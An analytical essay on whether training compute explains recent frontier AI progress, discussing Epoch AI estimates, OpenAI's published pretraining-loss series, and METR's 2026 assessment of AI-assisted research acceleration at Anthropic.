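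In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If their compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have reached 56 times GPT-4's. The largest training runs did grow at about that rate, but they didn't always produce the best models. So growth in the compute of final training runs is a poor explanation of progress at the frontier in this period.

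GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI had to run many experiments to develop GPT-5's training, and Epoch AI estimates, from projections, that the company's spending on research compute nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. GPT-5 also used test-time compute to reason before it answered.

In the same article, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was becoming such a large share of the total that OpenAI could not keep scaling it without increasing the total, and because OpenAI was about to bring many more chips online.

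The forecast was very probably right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it had trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*).

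The number of chips alone doesn't determine the compute, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure in FLOP. But 100,000 chips with the speed of Nvidia's older H100, running at a third of their peak, would take about 73 days to exceed Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. The Blackwell chips that OpenAI used are faster. It isn't clear whether the run also used more compute than Grok 4's, or whether most of the extra compute went to pretraining or to RL.

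## Internal records disclosed by AI developers

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-6 Astra, and leading developers now typically don't disclose this. In 2020, OpenAI published everything needed to calculate the figure for GPT-3. The estimate for GPT-4 relied on secondhand reports, and two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 19.

Reinforcement learning has made training compute harder for outsiders to estimate, as the conflicting figures for R1-Zero show. They also rarely learn about models that a company trains but doesn't release.

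A company's own staff know the compute used in every run, including the failures, and can compare old and new methods on the same data. In November 2026 the public got a partial view of such records when OpenAI published a series of losses for its models and Anthropic let METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, examine its internal data.

### OpenAI's loss series

The series covers OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining) from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured their loss on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the numbers because he wants developers to track loss as a shared measure and agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

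Loss here is log-perplexity, so e^(−loss) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the actual next token.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

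The unnamed model is the one that began solving open math problems when OpenAI's researchers tried it on them. It is probably either GPT-6.2, the newest released model in the series, or its internal successor. Microsoft tested its own model on the same code with OpenAI's permission, and described the result as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

The losses fell unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, then fell steeply through 2026. If GPT-5.2 was still near 0.91, the fall to 0.76 took about a year and was nearly twice as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

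OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. It says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. It doesn't separate the contribution of research from that of compute.

### Setting the losses against compute

OpenAI published no compute figures with the series, but outside estimates of compute match its shape fairly well. Training compute for most of the best models grew fairly little in the years after GPT-4, and the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The steep fall in loss came after that, in the same year as OpenAI's largest training run.

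Loss fell when OpenAI used much more compute and stayed about level otherwise. We should expect this if compute drives pretraining progress, but the pattern comes from a handful of models, and OpenAI's methods changed over the same period.

The level stretch is actually a little puzzling, because better methods should have lowered the loss even with the same compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then over the 2.75 years between the two models it improved by a factor of

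3^2.75 ≈ 20.

GPT-5.2 could then have matched GPT-4's loss with a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI may have used the gains roughly this way, to make models cheaper to serve, but it hasn't published the figures that would confirm this.

Nor can outsiders work backwards from loss to compute. Scaling laws relate compute to the reducible part of the loss, and OpenAI doesn't know the floor E for its codebase. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla formula, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth an increase in effective compute of

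((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.178).

| Assumed floor E | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 4.9× |
| 0.5 | 13× |
| 0.6 | 41× |

The exponent also comes from a different kind of text, so the true range is even wider. Effective compute includes the gains from better methods, which a reader would want to separate from the gains from more compute.

### A possible measurement artefact

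Toby Ord, whose argument about the returns to RL also drew on OpenAI's charts, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes in thezvi that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data.

One candidate is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict. Suppose it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of

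0.91 / 0.95 ≈ 0.96.

On that assumption, GPT-5.2's loss of about 0.91 would represent a real improvement of 5% that the chart doesn't show. The tokenizer change could explain part of the standstill, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which would remove the problem.

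The loss also depends on the choice of test text. A developer who adds more code to the training data will get a lower loss on code, but not necessarily the same improvement on other text. OpenAI warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what it trained them on. If OpenAI's models wrote part of the codebase, its newer models may also predict that part unusually well. These problems make the exact size of the 2026 fall less certain than its direction, but they are not enough to dismiss the fall. Microsoft's result shows that another company's model can reach a similar loss on the same code.

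### What the series leaves out

OpenAI says that reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Progress in 2025 illustrates this. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, it rose from about 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, and while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed.

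Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That seems right, at least for the abilities that benchmarks measure. It also makes the series hard to use as a record of overall progress, since two models with almost the same loss can have very different abilities.

Pachocki's example, which links the sudden results in mathematics to a loss of about 0.76, has a related weakness. The lower loss may well have been the main cause, but post-training was presumably improving too, and a single jump isn't enough to separate their effects.

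### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave its outside reviewers much more access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

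METR's list of what it saw, quoted in thezvi, includes training compute in many areas, the efficiency of pretraining and RL over time, chip utilisation, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

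The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period.

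*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits METR's graph with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its earlier Opus family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fit still shows a substantial acceleration, but a smaller one than a fit with a bend and no jump.

### What METR concluded about the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This surprised its team, which had reasoned that AI progress depends heavily on scaling compute and that other inputs have diminishing returns, so a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in those other inputs.

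Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, and people who write code faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

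Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

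The finding about compute therefore depends heavily on trust in METR. There is some reason to trust it, because it was willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. Anthropic had reported in August that its models had not yet reached the company's threshold for dramatically faster research, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they already had.

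The explanation for the speed-up is more open to dispute than the speed-up itself. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's might therefore be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving later.

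This is a good objection. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, as before, but RL's share of it rises from 1% to 10%. RL compute then grows 40-fold in that year, and models could improve much faster with no change in the growth of the total. METR had separate compute figures for different areas of training, so it could have looked for such a shift, but outsiders can't see them. The objection is strongest for late 2025, when METR also thinks other causes mattered. It is weaker for the continued fast pace in 2026, unless RL kept producing gains at the same rate.

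### Level and acceleration

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarised METR's finding under the words "More compute is not the driver". This is true of the speed-up in progress, but compute may still drive much of the progress itself. If its contribution stays the same each year, compute can add a great deal to progress without changing the pace.

Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates a doubled pace with an index that used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. To see where compute comes in, suppose that ten times the training compute adds 15 points and that compute grows fourfold a year, both before and after the change. Compute then contributes

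15 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 9 points a year

in both periods, and better methods supply the rest:

| Source of progress | Points a year before | Points a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Better methods | 6 | 21 | +15 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | +15 |

In this invented example, growth in compute explains none of the acceleration, but it still accounts for 30% of progress at the new pace. Over two years at the old pace and one at the new, it accounts for 27 of the 60 points gained, or 45%. If the company had stopped increasing its training compute when the pace changed, its models would have gained 21 points in the following year instead of 30.

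Anthropic's training compute was still growing. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company is definitely using more computing power, but that the speed-up comes from elsewhere. METR's finding concerns the last column of a table like this one. Filling in the first two columns would require the kind of estimate researchers try to get from regressions, which METR's headline results don't include.

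The example also assumes that the return on compute stays fixed. If new methods doubled it, so that ten times the compute added 30 points instead of 15, the same fourfold growth would add 18 points a year instead of 9. Stopping that growth would then reduce yearly progress by twice as much as before, even though compute was growing no faster. Dividing credit for the extra 9 points between the methods and the compute raises the same problem as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

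Compute can cause an acceleration when its own growth speeds up. This may partly explain OpenAI's steep fall in loss, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra's run was then the company's largest. OpenAI can therefore credit compute without contradicting METR's finding, which is about a different company, Anthropic, and about benchmark scores rather than pretraining loss.

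AI assistants also run on chips, and so do the extra experiments they make practical. If AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, then compute used outside the final training runs contributed to it.
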